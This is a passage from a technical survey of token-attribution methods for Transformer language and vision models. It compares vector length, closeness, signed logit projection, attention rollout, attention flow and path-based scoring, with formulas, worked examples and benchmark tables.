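| Yelp, business reviews | 0.082 | 0.212 | 0.221 | 0.064 | 0.108 | 0.138 |
| Singular or plural verb | 0.273 | 0.374 | 0.372 | 0.275 | 0.379 | 0.390 |

Most of the gain comes from replacing length with closeness. Manhattan distance adds little in BERT and somewhat more in RoBERTa.

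The comparison puts length at a slight disadvantage because these lengths are measured just after the attention normalization, halfway through the layer, where lengths agreed poorly with gradients in the GlobEnc experiments. GlobEnc, which also includes the second normalization, reached 0.174 on SST-2 and 0.207 on IMDB with BERT, so closeness still does clearly better. ALTI also stops at the halfway point, but oddly, this doesn't seem to hurt its results. Adding the second normalization made a negligible difference across ten copies of BERT. Manhattan distance can't fully explain this, since the Euclidean version does nearly as well.

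ALTI also beat integrated gradients on all four kinds of text, by 58% on average across models and datasets, but the gradient scores in this comparison were also unsigned. On SST-2, ALTI identified important tokens more consistently across the ten copies of BERT than gradient methods did, which somewhat reduces the concern about retraining.

ALTI stops at the final hidden state and leaves out the classifier, so the tokens in a review get the same scores whether one is explaining the "positive" or the "negative" class.

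### Projecting on a logit

Because the final hidden state of a pre-norm language model is a running sum, the logit of a possible next word with unembedding vector u is a sum too (leaving the final normalization aside for a moment):

logit = x⁰ · u + Σₗ Σⱼ aⱼˡ · u + Σₗ FFNˡ · u

where x⁰ is the embedding at the last position, aⱼˡ is everything that position j adds there through attention in layer l, and FFNˡ is the output of that layer's feed-forward block. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, take aⱼˡ · u as position j's contribution to the logit in layer l.

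By the time position j contributes to the logit, it holds a mixture of input tokens, so ALTI-Logit divides its contribution among them according to ALTI's shares, multiplied across the layers below. Suppose two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit, and one token supplied half of what the first position holds and a quarter of what the second holds. That token's score is 10·½ + 4·¼ = 6.

The sign comes entirely from the last step, from a position to the logit. ALTI's shares are never negative, so if one word weakens what another word wrote at position j in an early layer, ALTI-Logit can't record that as opposition. It also leaves the feed-forward terms unassigned, so the token scores alone don't add up to the logit. The token scores and feed-forward contributions together do, apart from biases, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras,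 Puri and colleagues, 2025).

Signed projection is still useful for those feed-forward terms. The block's output is a sum of one fixed vector per hidden unit, each multiplied by the unit's activation, so each unit contributes separately to the logit. For example, a token trace that ends at the attention blocks would leave out a GPT-2 unit, found by Ferrando and colleagues, that favors singular nouns such as "movie" over plurals such as "movies" after "this" or "that".

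Tests of ALTI-Logit covered six GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, using sentences in which known words determine the right continuation. The target was the difference between two logits, such as the logit for "has" minus the logit for "have". ALTI-Logit ranked the decisive words higher than gradient-based methods or word erasure did. A simpler version, which treats every position as if it still held only its own token, did about as well overall but worse when the decisive word was far from the prediction. This makes sense because information from a distant word has more chances to pass through other positions first.

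Translation gives the cleanest comparison between the different scores. It is the word alignment test from before, with German words matched to the English word being written. The table shows error rates in the best layer, for a model trained from scratch (averaged over five runs) and for M2M, a multilingual model:

| Score for each German word | Own model | M2M |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 48.6 | 96.4 |
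| Length | 41.4 | not reported |
| Distance to the attention block's output | 38.8 | 36.4 |
| Projection on the English word's logit | 26.0 | 27.3 |

Projection has an advantage here because it is the only method given the English word to explain, but that is also the reason to use it. In the earlier test, length did much better when matched to the word the model had just read, so it does find sensible alignments, but not for the word the model is about to produce.

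The sign of a contribution matters most when two heads attend to the same token but have opposite effects on the prediction. In sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ...", the correct next word is "Mary". Wang and colleagues (2023) found that some late heads in GPT-2 Small copy the correct name to the output, while others lower its score. ALTI-Logit gave the name a positive contribution through the copying heads and a negative one through the others. Scoring by vector length would count both as strong contributions from "Mary".

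### Choosing the direction

The unembedding vector u isn't quite the right direction, because the model normalizes the final hidden state before reading it, and because the absolute size of a logit means little. Adding 5 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, use

w = γ ⊙ (u − ū) / s

where γ and s are the gain and the observed denominator of the final normalization and ū is the average unembedding vector over the vocabulary. For a difference between two logits, one replaces u − ū with the difference between the two unembedding vectors.

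The gain can change the ranking. If a target reads both coordinates of the original toy state equally, C contributes 2.10 and B 0.60. With the earlier gains of 2 and 0.5 and denominator of 1.57, C contributes 0.67 and B 0.76.

Subtracting the average logit matters even more. GPT-2's raw logits are around −100, so scores that must add up to the logit have to include this large negative offset. When Chen and colleagues applied AttnLRP, a relevance propagation method, to the raw logits, the scores had a negative total in 99.5% of their examples and ranked tokens better than chance in only 6%. Subtracting the average logit fixed this.

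### Following the strongest contributions back

ALTI's closeness measure can also trace a route through the network. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) starts at the final hidden state and lists the vectors that sum to it: one for every attention head and source position, one for the skip connection and one for the feed-forward block. It scores each vector by its closeness to the sum, keeps those above a threshold of a few percent, and repeats the procedure from wherever those vectors came from. The result is a small graph leading back to the input tokens.

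In GPT-2 Small, the graphs for the "Mary and John" sentences consisted largely of heads that earlier researchers had found by activation patching. They also contained several heads that are active on almost any text, which disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for control sentences without a repeated name. Processing fifty sentences took 5 seconds, compared with a published time of 8 minutes for an automated patching method. Because the method doesn't require control sentences, they also applied it to 1,000 ordinary sentences in Llama 2 7B, where they found heads specialized in reading the previous token or in joining pieces of a word. *The Same But Different* (2024) used both approaches on multilingual models and reports the same tradeoff, in that Ferrando and Voita's method needs no matched pairs of inputs but finds larger circuits with more generic parts.

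Scoring every head separately can give a token a positive score even when its net contribution is zero. Suppose two heads read the same token and write (1, 0) and (−1, 0), while the full sum is (2, 1). The two vectors cancel, but the first scores 1 and the maximum turns the second's −1 into 0, so the token's score is positive. Adding the heads' vectors before scoring them, as ALTI does, avoids this. The feed-forward block enters as one undivided vector, so it generally scores higher than any single head.

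### Changes of length and direction in vision models

A vision Transformer treats small patches of an image as tokens. For these models, Wu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Token Transformation Matters*, compare each transformed vector with the hidden state it came from, instead of with a sum or a target. Their method, TokenTM, multiplies the attention weight on token j by

( ‖f(xⱼ)‖ / ‖xⱼ‖ ) · exp( cos(xⱼ, f(xⱼ)) ) / Σₖ exp( cos(xₖ, f(xₖ)) )

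The first factor is the change in length. The rest is a softmax over cosines, which is larger for tokens whose direction has changed less. TokenTM also multiplies by the gradient of the class probability with respect to each attention weight, with negative gradients set to zero, and averages over the heads. It then adds 1 to each token's weight for itself to account for the skip connection. It applies a similar factor to feed-forward blocks, without attention or gradients. The calculation starts from the lengths of the input embeddings, so in the first layer ‖xⱼ‖ cancels and leaves the attention weight times the length of f(xⱼ), adjusted for direction.

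In the original toy case, suppose f(A) points the same way as A's hidden state and f(B) is at right angles to B's. If we ignore the gradients, the ratio of B's score to A's then falls from 4.3 to 1.6. This change doesn't depend on the target or on C's state. Changing a vector's direction may be how a value matrix writes something useful, so I see no general reason to lower a token's score for it.

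Another problem is that the softmax shrinks the contribution of attention relative to the skip connection as the number of image patches grows, whatever the layer computes. The softmax values add up to 1 over all tokens, so with 200 patches the average is 0.005.

TokenTM did better than eight other methods in most tests, though often by little. When Wu and colleagues used its heat maps to separate objects from their background, with a model called DeiT, 81.8% of pixels were correct, compared with 79.2% for the best alternative. On ViT-B, its AOPC was 0.764 against 0.721. Their own breakdown on ViT-B shows where the improvement comes from:

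| Version | Correct pixels | Accuracy while removing top pixels (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention, layers not combined | 52.9% | 31.95 |
| Layers combined | 76.3% | 16.98 |
| With change of length | 77.5% | 16.28 |
| With change of length and direction | 78.2% | 16.18 |

Combining the layers accounts for almost all of the improvement. Length and direction together add 1.9 points to the share of correct pixels, and direction alone barely changes the removal test results. Maps that cover the object also score well on the pixel measure, even if the model relied on the background.

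### Scoring without a decomposition

Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2024), in *NormXLogit*, skip the decomposition altogether. They apply the model's output head, the part that turns a hidden state into class logits, to the final hidden state at each token's own position. They then multiply the logit of the predicted class by the length of the token's input embedding:

score of token i = ‖xᵢ⁰‖ · logit(xᵢᴸ)

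where L is the number of layers. The embedding's length serves as a measure of how informative the word is, since rarer words tend to have longer embeddings.

Computing logits from each token's final state works for almost any architecture and takes one run of the model. But a BERT classifier uses only the classification token's final state to make its prediction, so logits computed from the other tokens' final states can't be contributions to that prediction. At best, they indicate which tokens have final states that resemble the answer.

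As an indicator, the score does fairly well. These are AOPC values on SST-2 and MNLI, averaged over removal levels:

| Score | Llama 2 7B, SST-2 | BERT, SST-2 | Llama 2 7B, MNLI | BERT, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.256 | 0.245 | 0.421 | 0.361 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.220 | 0.367 | 0.448 | 0.466 |
| Embedding length only | 0.299 | 0.311 | 0.420 | 0.393 |
| Output head only | 0.341 | 0.364 | 0.518 | 0.566 |
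| NormXLogit | 0.341 | 0.423 | 0.519 | 0.556 |
| DecompX | not applicable | 0.574 | not applicable | 0.585 |

In Llama 2, the embedding's length adds essentially nothing to the output head. In BERT, it helps on one task and slightly hurts on the other. DecompX passes contribution vectors through the classifier, which gives each token a signed part of the class logit. It performs better on both BERT tasks.

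On a third task, rating how similar two sentences are, DecompX did worse than NormXLogit. For this task, Abbasi and colleagues used the lengths of DecompX's final vectors as scores instead of passing the vectors through the output head, which NormXLogit did use. In BERT, these lengths did worse than the lengths of the input embeddings. The result is therefore better evidence about the choice of score than about the decomposition.

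### Signed credit through the whole network

ALTI-Logit uses signed contributions only in its last step, while UNPACK, the method of Chen and colleagues, keeps the signs all the way back to the input. UNPACK holds the attention weights and feed-forward unit activations at their observed values, which turns the network into a graph of linear connections. Each head and feed-forward block starts with a credit equal to the projection of its output onto w.

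UNPACK then divides a head's credit among the positions it reads, and a feed-forward block's credit among its units, in proportion to what each one wrote along w. It then passes the credit to the earlier parts of the network that produced those positions or units. UNPACK splits a head's credit equally among its queries, keys and values, so a token can get credit for directing attention as well as for supplying content. The equal split is a choice that doesn't follow from the architecture. Further down, the method projects onto what the block wrote instead of onto w, and repeats these steps until all the credit reaches the input embeddings.

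Projecting on the output reduces the credit given to attention sinks. When Chen and colleagues divided credit by attention weights alone, the first token got 28.9% of the positive credit on the "Mary and John" sentences and received the most credit in 32% of them. With projection, its share was 18.8%, and it never received the most credit.

Cancellation is a serious problem for any method that divides credit in proportion to signed numbers. In the altered toy case, attention adds −0.56 from A and +0.60 from B along w, for a total of 0.04, so their shares are −1,400% and +1,500%. This is harmless at the first step, because multiplying the shares by 0.04 returns the original numbers, but the product of such factors over many layers can become very large. UNPACK therefore never divides by less than 0.8 times the sum of the absolute values, here 0.8 · 1.16 = 0.93. A and B then get −0.024 and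 +0.026. They keep their signs but are 23 times smaller, and most of the credit is lost.

This limit takes effect whenever more than a tenth of the absolute total has the minority sign, which is probably common in real layers. But without it, the method ranked tokens better than chance on only 53% of 15 test texts, compared with 100% at every setting from 0.2 upward. UNPACK's scores are best read as a signed ranking, because their sizes depend on how much cancellation occurred as credit was passed along.

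Chen and colleagues compared UNPACK with Information Flow Routes, AttnLRP and CP-LRP, a variant of AttnLRP that holds the attention weights fixed. They used 300 ordinary sentences and GPT-2 Small, set the input embeddings to zero one by one, and measured the gap in the predicted word's probability between removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant first:

| Method | Gap (higher is better) | Sentences with a positive gap |
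|---|---|---|
| UNPACK | 0.085 | 100% |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.084 | 99% |
| AttnLRP | 0.066 | 99% |
| CP-LRP | 0.049 | 91% |
| Random order | −0.001 | 49% |

Information Flow Routes uses unsigned scores that don't depend on the word being explained, yet it performs about as well as UNPACK. Perhaps the tokens that contribute most in ordinary text usually support the model's top prediction, in which case signs hardly affect the ranking.

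A second experiment does depend on the target. In a text with three different names, the last name should support predicting itself more than it supports predicting another name. If that last name repeats an earlier one, GPT-2 suppresses it, and its support for itself should fall. The table gives the name's credit as a percentage of all positive credit:

| Method | New name, predicting itself | New name, predicting another name | Repeated name, predicting itself |
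|---|---|---|---|
| UNPACK | 23.9 | 8.7 | 7.3 |
| AttnLRP | 54.5 | −4.3 | 2.1 |
| CP-LRP | 73.9 | 2.5 | 26.2 |
| Information Flow Routes | 7.2 | 7.2 | 4.8 |

The three signed methods distinguish the two targets and show the suppression. Information Flow Routes necessarily gives both targets the same score, 7.2. Chen and colleagues point out that nobody knows the correct values here, so a larger drop doesn't mean a method is better.

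Signed credit can still differ from causal effect. In GPT-2 Small, heads in the first layer received a lot of credit whether or not a name was repeated. A head in the fourth layer that detects repeated names supplied 4.4% of the credit entering the suppressing heads when a name was repeated and 0.2% otherwise. Comparing credit on texts with and without a repeated name shows which heads are specific to the task, but this requires a suitable control text.

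### Which score to use

Length is the right choice for describing what a hidden state contains or how strongly one part of the network feeds another, because these questions involve no particular answer and so give no direction to project onto. ALTI is better when contributions may cancel. Chen and colleagues give some evidence that length is informative here. They measured the length of a component's vector after it passes through a feed-forward block's first matrix, then removed that vector from the inputs of later feed-forward blocks. Among components of the same layer, length predicted the rise in perplexity well, with average rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.96 in five Pythia models.

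To show which tokens support an answer, the score should be a signed projection, preferably onto the difference between that answer and a specific alternative. A small net score can hide strong positive and negative contributions that cancel out, so it helps to compare the net total with the sum of the absolute values. When these are as far apart as 0.04 and 1.16, the positive and negative contributions belong in separate lists.

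## Combining the layers

Hidden states are mixtures of tokens from the second layer on, so tracing an output back to the words of the text requires linking the layers. Methods differ in whether they pass a number or a whole vector from layer to layer, and in whether they add up all routes through the network or choose one.

### Rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced rollout for models in which every position can read every other. They write a layer as

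V′ = V + A V = (A + I) V

where the rows of V are the hidden states, A is the attention matrix averaged over heads, and I is the identity matrix, which stands for the skip connection. Halving the sum makes each row add up to 1 again:

Â = ½ A + ½ I

Rollout then multiplies these matrices over the L layers, R = Âₗ ⋯ Â₂ Â₁. The entry of R in row i and column j is the share of position i that comes from input token j. It is the sum of the weights of all routes from the token to the position, where a route's weight is the product of the matrix entries along it.

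For example, suppose a model has two layers. In the second layer, the output position takes 10% from position X and 30% from position Y. In the first layer, X took 60% from token P, while Y took 20% from P and 40% from token Q. P reaches the output by two routes, so its rollout score is 0.1·0.6 + 0.3·0.2 = 0.12. Q has only one route but gets the same score, 0.3·0.4 = 0.12.

The equation leaves out the value and output matrices, the normalization and the feed-forward block. It treats a transformed vector as if it were the hidden state, so a heavily weighted vector counts in full even if it is very short. The skip connection's share is also fixed at one half rather than measured.

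In its first test, rollout improved on raw attention. Abnar and Zuidema trained a small six-layer model to predict whether the next verb is singular or plural, then replaced one token at a time with an "unknown" token and measured how much the prediction changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for attention weights and 0.71 for rollout. However, first-layer attention weights alone reached 0.69. They also compared both methods with gradients on 100 texts, using a sentiment classifier with pretrained weights. In that model's last layer, the correlations were only 0.09 for attention weights and 0.13 for rollout.

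### How the skip share compounds

A small error in the skip share of one layer becomes a large one after many layers. With BERT-base's measured mixing ratio of 18.8%, about 8% of a token stays at its own position through all 12 layers, if nothing that leaves a position ever returns. With the 48.6% that equal mixing gives, the same calculation leaves only

(1 − 0.486)¹² ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

Both figures are arithmetic, not measurements, but they show that a ratio 2.6 times as high leaves an own share about 240 times smaller.

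In BERT, some of the information that leaves a position returns through other positions. The table shows the calculated result for a text of 122 tokens, assuming each position takes equal amounts from all the others.

| Mixing ratio | Own share, nothing returns | Own share, even mixing | Share of each other token, even mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48.6% | 0.03% | 0.85% | 0.82% |
| 18.8% | 8.2% | 8.8% | 0.75% |

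At a token's own position, rollout with equal mixing gives that token a share hardly larger than its neighbours' shares. Using the measured ratio instead raises its share to almost 12 times that of any other token. Abnar and Zuidema noticed the effect of equal mixing in their plots, where the skip connections faded in the higher layers.

Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, describe the same loss mathematically. They use the Dobrushin coefficient, which measures the largest difference between two rows of the rollout matrix:

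κ(R) = ½ maxᵢ,ₖ Σⱼ |Rᵢⱼ − Rₖⱼ|

κ is 1 if two rows have nothing in common and 0 if all rows are identical. When κ is small, every row is close to the average row, so rollout may still rank the input tokens but gives nearly the same ranking for every output position. In the evenly mixed text above, κ is 0.0003 at a ratio of 48.6% and 0.08 at 18.8%.

Biccari and colleagues trained small Transformers to predict a person's age from metabolic measurements, and found that the rows became more alike with depth. They used rollout only to describe how attention spreads through the layers, and warned against reading it as a faithful attribution.

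### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema's second method, attention flow, uses the same matrices Â but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. A token's score is the largest amount that can flow between it and the output position without exceeding any pipe's capacity. The amount entering each intermediate position must equal the amount leaving it.

A route can carry only as much as its narrowest step. In the example, P can send 0.10 through X and 0.20 through Y, totaling 0.30. Q can send 0.30 through Y, since the second step is narrower than the first. The two tokens tie again, but both score higher than under rollout.

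Attention flow gives more weight than rollout to a route made of several moderate weights because it doesn't penalize the route for its length. In the verb experiment, it reached its best correlation earlier, with 0.70 in the third layer against 0.51 for rollout, but the two were level by the last layer. Attention flow also takes much longer to compute. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the length of the text multiplies the computation by four for rollout and by sixteen for attention flow.

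Attention flow computes a separate maximum for each token, so it can count the same capacity for two tokens. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, instead send one flow from all output positions to all input tokens at once, but more than one flow can then reach the maximum. In the example, P and Q can together supply 0.60 to Y, but Y can pass on only 0.30 to the output, so many splits between the tokens give the same maximum. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht found that such ties are common in practice.

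They make the answer unique by adding a penalty that grows without limit as the flow f through any connection approaches zero or its capacity u:

−μ Σ ( log f + log(u − f) )

Here μ is a small positive number and the sum runs over all connections. This favors solutions that spread the flow across tokens instead of giving it all to one.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values, but the proof gives little information about the model. They define the value of a group of tokens as the sum of the flows through its members. Each token's Shapley value is therefore its own flow, as it would be for any set of numbers added up this way.

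Their other change is to the capacities. They average one of three quantities over the heads: the attention weights, the positive part of their gradients, or the positive part of weight times gradient. The connections contain no separate term for the skip connection. These are the AOPC values for one encoder model per dataset, averaged over removal levels from 10% to 90%:

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon reviews | AG News |
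|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, no flow | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| Flow with attention weights | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |
| Flow with gradients | 0.412 | 0.491 | 0.396 | 0.421 | 0.366 |
| Flow with weights × gradients | 0.427 | 0.498 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.398 |
| Best method without flow | 0.405 | 0.371 | 0.443 | 0.434 | 0.393 |

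Attention flow computed from attention weights times gradients performs best on every dataset except Yelp. Most of its advantage over plain attention flow comes from the gradients, which are specific to the predicted class. Flow computed from attention weights alone never beats the best other method. Rollout does worse than raw attention on four of the five datasets, so combining the layers does not by itself improve results.

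Azarkhalili and Libbrecht say the main limitation is running time, because the optimization slows down on longer texts and is hard to parallelize.

### From numbers to vectors

A more direct repair keeps rollout's multiplication but puts better numbers into the matrices. GlobEnc uses the lengths of the contribution vectors, while ALTI uses how close each vector is to their sum. Both include the actual skip connection and scale each row to add up to 1 before multiplying the layers' matrices. This corrects the skip connection's share, but it still reduces each vector to one number at every layer.

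Each token's share of a position isn't enough to predict what the next layer will do with the vector there. Suppose position B holds (1, 0) from token A and (0, 1) from token B. A head in the next layer reads position B, and its matrices keep only the second coordinate, so everything it writes comes from token B. Rollout records only that each token supplied half of the position, so it assigns half of the credit to A. It also can't represent cancellation between two routes that carry opposite vectors, because its entries are never negative.

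DecompX avoids both errors by carrying the vectors themselves forward. Modarressi and colleagues keep one contribution vector for every pair of position and input token. Let cᵢₖ be the part of position i's hidden state that comes from token k. At the start, cᵢᵢ is the token's embedding and all other parts are zero. Each layer of a post-norm model then changes them as follows:

1. Attention gives token k the part Σₕ Σⱼ αʰᵢⱼ cⱼₖ Wʰ, where Wʰ combines the head's value and output matrices. The sum over j collects what token k had already contributed to every position that i reads.
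2. The skip connection adds the old part cᵢₖ.
3. Normalization rescales each part with the denominator observed for the whole hidden state.
4. The feed-forward block multiplies each part by its matrices and by the observed slope of the activation function.
5. The second skip connection adds the parts that entered the feed-forward block, and the second normalization works like the first.

DecompX divides the biases among the tokens at each step, so the parts always add up to the actual hidden state. After the last layer, it passes the parts at the classification token's position through the classifier in the same way. This gives each token one signed number per class, and the numbers for a class add up exactly to its logit.

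Modarressi and colleagues put DecompX through the same masking test on BERT-base as GlobEnc. The table gives AOPC for each method, followed by versions of DecompX with one part left out:

| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc with the feed-forward block | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
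| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| DecompX without biases | 0.635 | 0.705 | 0.437 | 0.615 |
| DecompX without the feed-forward block | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| DecompX without the classifier | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |

DecompX beats the other methods by a wide margin on all four tasks. In a second test, Modarressi and colleagues trained a new BERT on only the top-scored tokens (20% of a single text or 40% of a pair). The model scored 92.2 on SST-2 with DecompX's selection and 88.3 with ALTI's, the next best. On the other tasks DecompX led by 1.7 to 4.9 points. When they kept 10% of the tokens in each film review, chosen by DecompX, the original model's accuracy fell by 2.6 points from 92.9%. It fell by 7.3 points with the best competing vector-based method and by 15.6 with the best gradient method.

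The last row of the table is the best evidence on whether propagating vectors works better than rollout. Without the classifier, DecompX scores tokens by the lengths of their final vectors, much as GlobEnc does. It scores 0.026 to 0.058 higher than the version of GlobEnc that includes the feed-forward block on three tasks, and 0.038 lower on SST-2. ALTI, which uses rollout, beats this version of DecompX on two of the four tasks. Modarressi and colleagues say the comparison shows a clear benefit from propagating vectors, which holds for most of the tasks but not for SST-2.

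Most of DecompX's lead comes from projecting the vectors onto the predicted class, which raises AOPC on SST-2 from 0.288 to 0.627. The sign of the projection probably matters a great deal, because masking only the words that support the prediction leaves the words against it, and these can reverse the outcome. Averaged over masking levels, the model's accuracy on SST-2 fell to 40.8%, below chance for a two-class task. The gradient methods in the comparison used unsigned lengths, so they couldn't benefit in the same way. Still, the signed projection requires carrying the vectors to the end, and rollout has no vectors left to project.

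The feed-forward block also helps more here than in GlobEnc, except on QNLI, where removing it changes almost nothing. Its benefit seems to depend on keeping each vector's direction, because the classifier can then use changes that hardly affect the vector's length.

DecompX still holds the attention weights fixed, so a token that only directs attention to another token gets no credit. Modarressi and colleagues tested DecompX on English classification with BERT and RoBERTa, but lacked the resources to evaluate larger models.

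### Why adding up routes favors early tokens

Rollout can also favor early tokens in a causal language model, where each position reads only itself and earlier ones. A route from an early token to the last position can pass through any position in between, while a route from a recent token has few positions to pass through. Abnar and Zuidema warned that both rollout and attention flow would have this bias in such models and suggested adjusting for the number of positions each token can read.

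The number of routes from position s to position t through L layers is

N = (t − s + L − 1)! / ( (t − s)! (L − 1)! )

With three layers, there is one route from a position to itself, three from the previous token (the information can move in any of the three layers), six from the token two positions back, and ten from the token three positions back. With 28 layers, there are 28 routes from the previous token and about 3·10²⁷ from a token 100 positions back.

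Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, proved what this does to the scores if every connection has the same weight c and there are at least two layers:

| Score for the token at s | Value |
|---|---|
| Rollout | cᴸ · N |
| Attention flow | c · (t − s + 1) |
| Strongest single route | the same for every token |

Rollout adds up all N routes, so it increases steeply with distance from the output. Attention flow increases more slowly because routes that share a connection must share its capacity. There are t − s + 1 routes with no connection in common. Each goes from s to its own position in the first layer, stays there, and moves to t in the last layer. Together, these routes use all the capacity of the connections leading from s toward t.

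Real attention weights aren't equal, but attention flow has the same bias for another reason. In the last layer, information from token s can reach the answer position t only through positions s to t. The sum of the last layer's attention weights on those positions limits the flow, and this limit can only fall as s moves closer to t. In one of the models that Jin and colleagues tested, attention flow equaled this limit, so the score depended only on the last layer's weights and couldn't show whether earlier layers attended to token s at all.

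The skip connection pulls in the other direction, since it keeps information at its current position. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, study a rollout in which attention has a share λ that can differ between layers:

R = (1 − λ) I + λ A

If earlier positions put more of their attention on the start of the text than later positions do, each additional layer shifts the last position's rollout toward the beginning. This condition holds almost exactly for the averaged matrices used in the analysis. A smaller λ and position encodings that favor nearby tokens both shift the rollout toward recent tokens. Together, these effects can produce a U-shape, with the most weight at both ends of the text.

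*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proved that, without skip connections, everything collapses onto the first token as depth grows without limit. Herasimchyk and colleagues show that a skip connection with a constant share only delays this collapse. Under their assumptions, later tokens keep a share only if the sum of λ over infinitely many layers is finite. In a causal model, information that leaves a position cannot return to it, so the position's own share is the product of its shares at each layer. With equal mixing and no attention from the last position to itself, that position's own share after 36 layers would be 0.5³⁶, or about one part in 70 billion.

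They measure λ from vector lengths:

λ = ( ‖x + a‖ + ‖a‖ − ‖x‖ ) / ( 2 ‖x + a‖ )

where x is the hidden state before attention and a is what attention adds. This averages two answers: the length of a by itself, and the length gained when a joins x. For token C in the toy case, x is (0, 2) and a is (0.74, 0.10), so λ is 22%.

To test the theory, Herasimchyk and colleagues compared the rollout at the last position with gradients, averaged over 1,000 texts of 256 tokens. They used three collections of text and ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. For models with ALiBi, an encoding that lowers attention scores in proportion to distance, they removed the text's content and kept only the mask and the distance penalties. For the other models, they used averaged contributions scored by closeness to the attention output, as in ALTI.

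| Skip share in each layer | Average distance from the gradient profile |
|---|---|
| None | 0.62 |
| One half | 0.60 |
| Measured | 0.09 |

The distance is how far, on average, influence would have to move to match the other profile, as a fraction of the text's length. Equal mixing is almost as bad as leaving out the skip connection, while measured mixing comes close to the gradients in all 30 combinations of model and text. When the researchers rescaled the attention outputs in six models, the theory correctly predicted in all 24 comparisons whether influence would shift toward early or recent tokens.

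This is strong evidence that the size of the skip connection affects rollout's position bias. But the evidence is about a position's average influence across many texts, and a method could match that average while ranking the words in any particular text badly.

The formula for λ also measures lengths over all tokens of a text at once, which could be a problem in models with massive activations. Suppose the first token's hidden state has length 1,000, and 255 other tokens have hidden states of length 10 and receive attention vectors of length 3 at right angles to their hidden states. The formula gives a λ of about 2% for the whole text, but 16% for each ordinary token alone. The close match with gradients therefore doesn't prove that λ is the mixing ratio of a typical token.

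### The path of least resistance

Jin and colleagues take the opposite approach from rollout and score only the strongest route. Their method, RIFT, treats each weight in rollout's matrix Â as an electrical conductance, so a connection with weight c has resistance 1/c. The resistance of a route is the sum over its steps, and a token's score is

RIFT(s) = 1 / (smallest resistance of any route from s to the output)

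In the earlier example, P's better route has a resistance of 1/0.2 + 1/0.3 = 8.3, while Q's only route has 1/0.4 + 1/0.3 = 5.8. The table compares all the scores for that example, including the widest path, which takes the route with the largest minimum weight:

| Score | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Attention flow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Widest path | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| RIFT | 0.12 | 0.17 |

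RIFT ranks Q first because it doesn't add P's two weaker routes together. A single very weak step makes a route's resistance large, so the route's score depends mostly on its weakest step.

The search starts at the output and works down one layer at a time, keeping the lowest resistance from each position. This finds the best route for every token in one pass. It took 0.9 to 3.4 milliseconds per prompt on one processor thread, compared with about 73 seconds for attention flow on the natural-text prompts.

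Jin and colleagues tested RIFT on three Qwen3 models and one Llama 3.2 model, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Most prompts were synthetic lookup tasks, such as finding the letter listed after "river" among other records. The rest were questions with one-word answers about Wikipedia paragraphs. In each prompt, they replaced 12 words, one at a time, with another word of the same kind and measured the change in the answer's score. They did this twice with different random replacements and averaged the absolute changes.

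They first hypothesized that effective resistance, which combines all routes as an electrical circuit does, would predict these changes. In exploratory experiments, the strongest route predicted them better. They then froze the code, the sample sizes and the rule for success before measuring the effects on 576 new prompts, in nine datasets of 64. This makes it less likely that RIFT's results come from choosing the best of many methods after the fact.

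These are the average rank correlations with the replacement effects, by task:

| Task | Prompts | RIFT | Token distance | Rollout | Attention flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one value | 283 | 0.55 | −0.11 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Look up a value in two steps | 34 | 0.68 | 0.50 | −0.03 | −0.50 |
| Recall the first of two values | 131 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| Questions about Wikipedia text | 128 | 0.68 | −0.15 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

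Across the nine datasets, RIFT's correlation with the effects of replacing words was 0.52 to 0.68, and none of the three baselines chosen in advance exceeded 0.37. These effects are noisy, and those of two replacements of the same word had a correlation of only 0.59 to 0.71. RIFT's correlation with the effect of a single replacement was 77 to 96% as high as the correlation between the two replacements' effects.

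Attention flow ranked the words exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 Qwen3 prompts, but the measured effects barely depended on position, because the relevant record or sentence could appear anywhere. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the U-shaped profile that Herasimchyk and colleagues found, because they averaged gradients over ordinary texts, while Jin and colleagues replaced selected words in retrieval tasks. When Jin and colleagues used gradients as the standard instead, rollout matched or beat RIFT in two of the seven synthetic datasets.

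Much of RIFT's success comes from how simple the routes are in these tasks. In 94 to 100% of prompts, the best route for the word that holds the answer moves between positions only once. The word's information stays in place, moves to the answer position in one layer, and stays there. Taking the largest attention weight from the answer position to each word, over all layers, already gives correlations of about 0.38 to 0.60, calculated from the differences that Jin and colleagues report. RIFT improves on this by 0.03 to 0.20, and the widest path does about as well as RIFT in four of the nine datasets.

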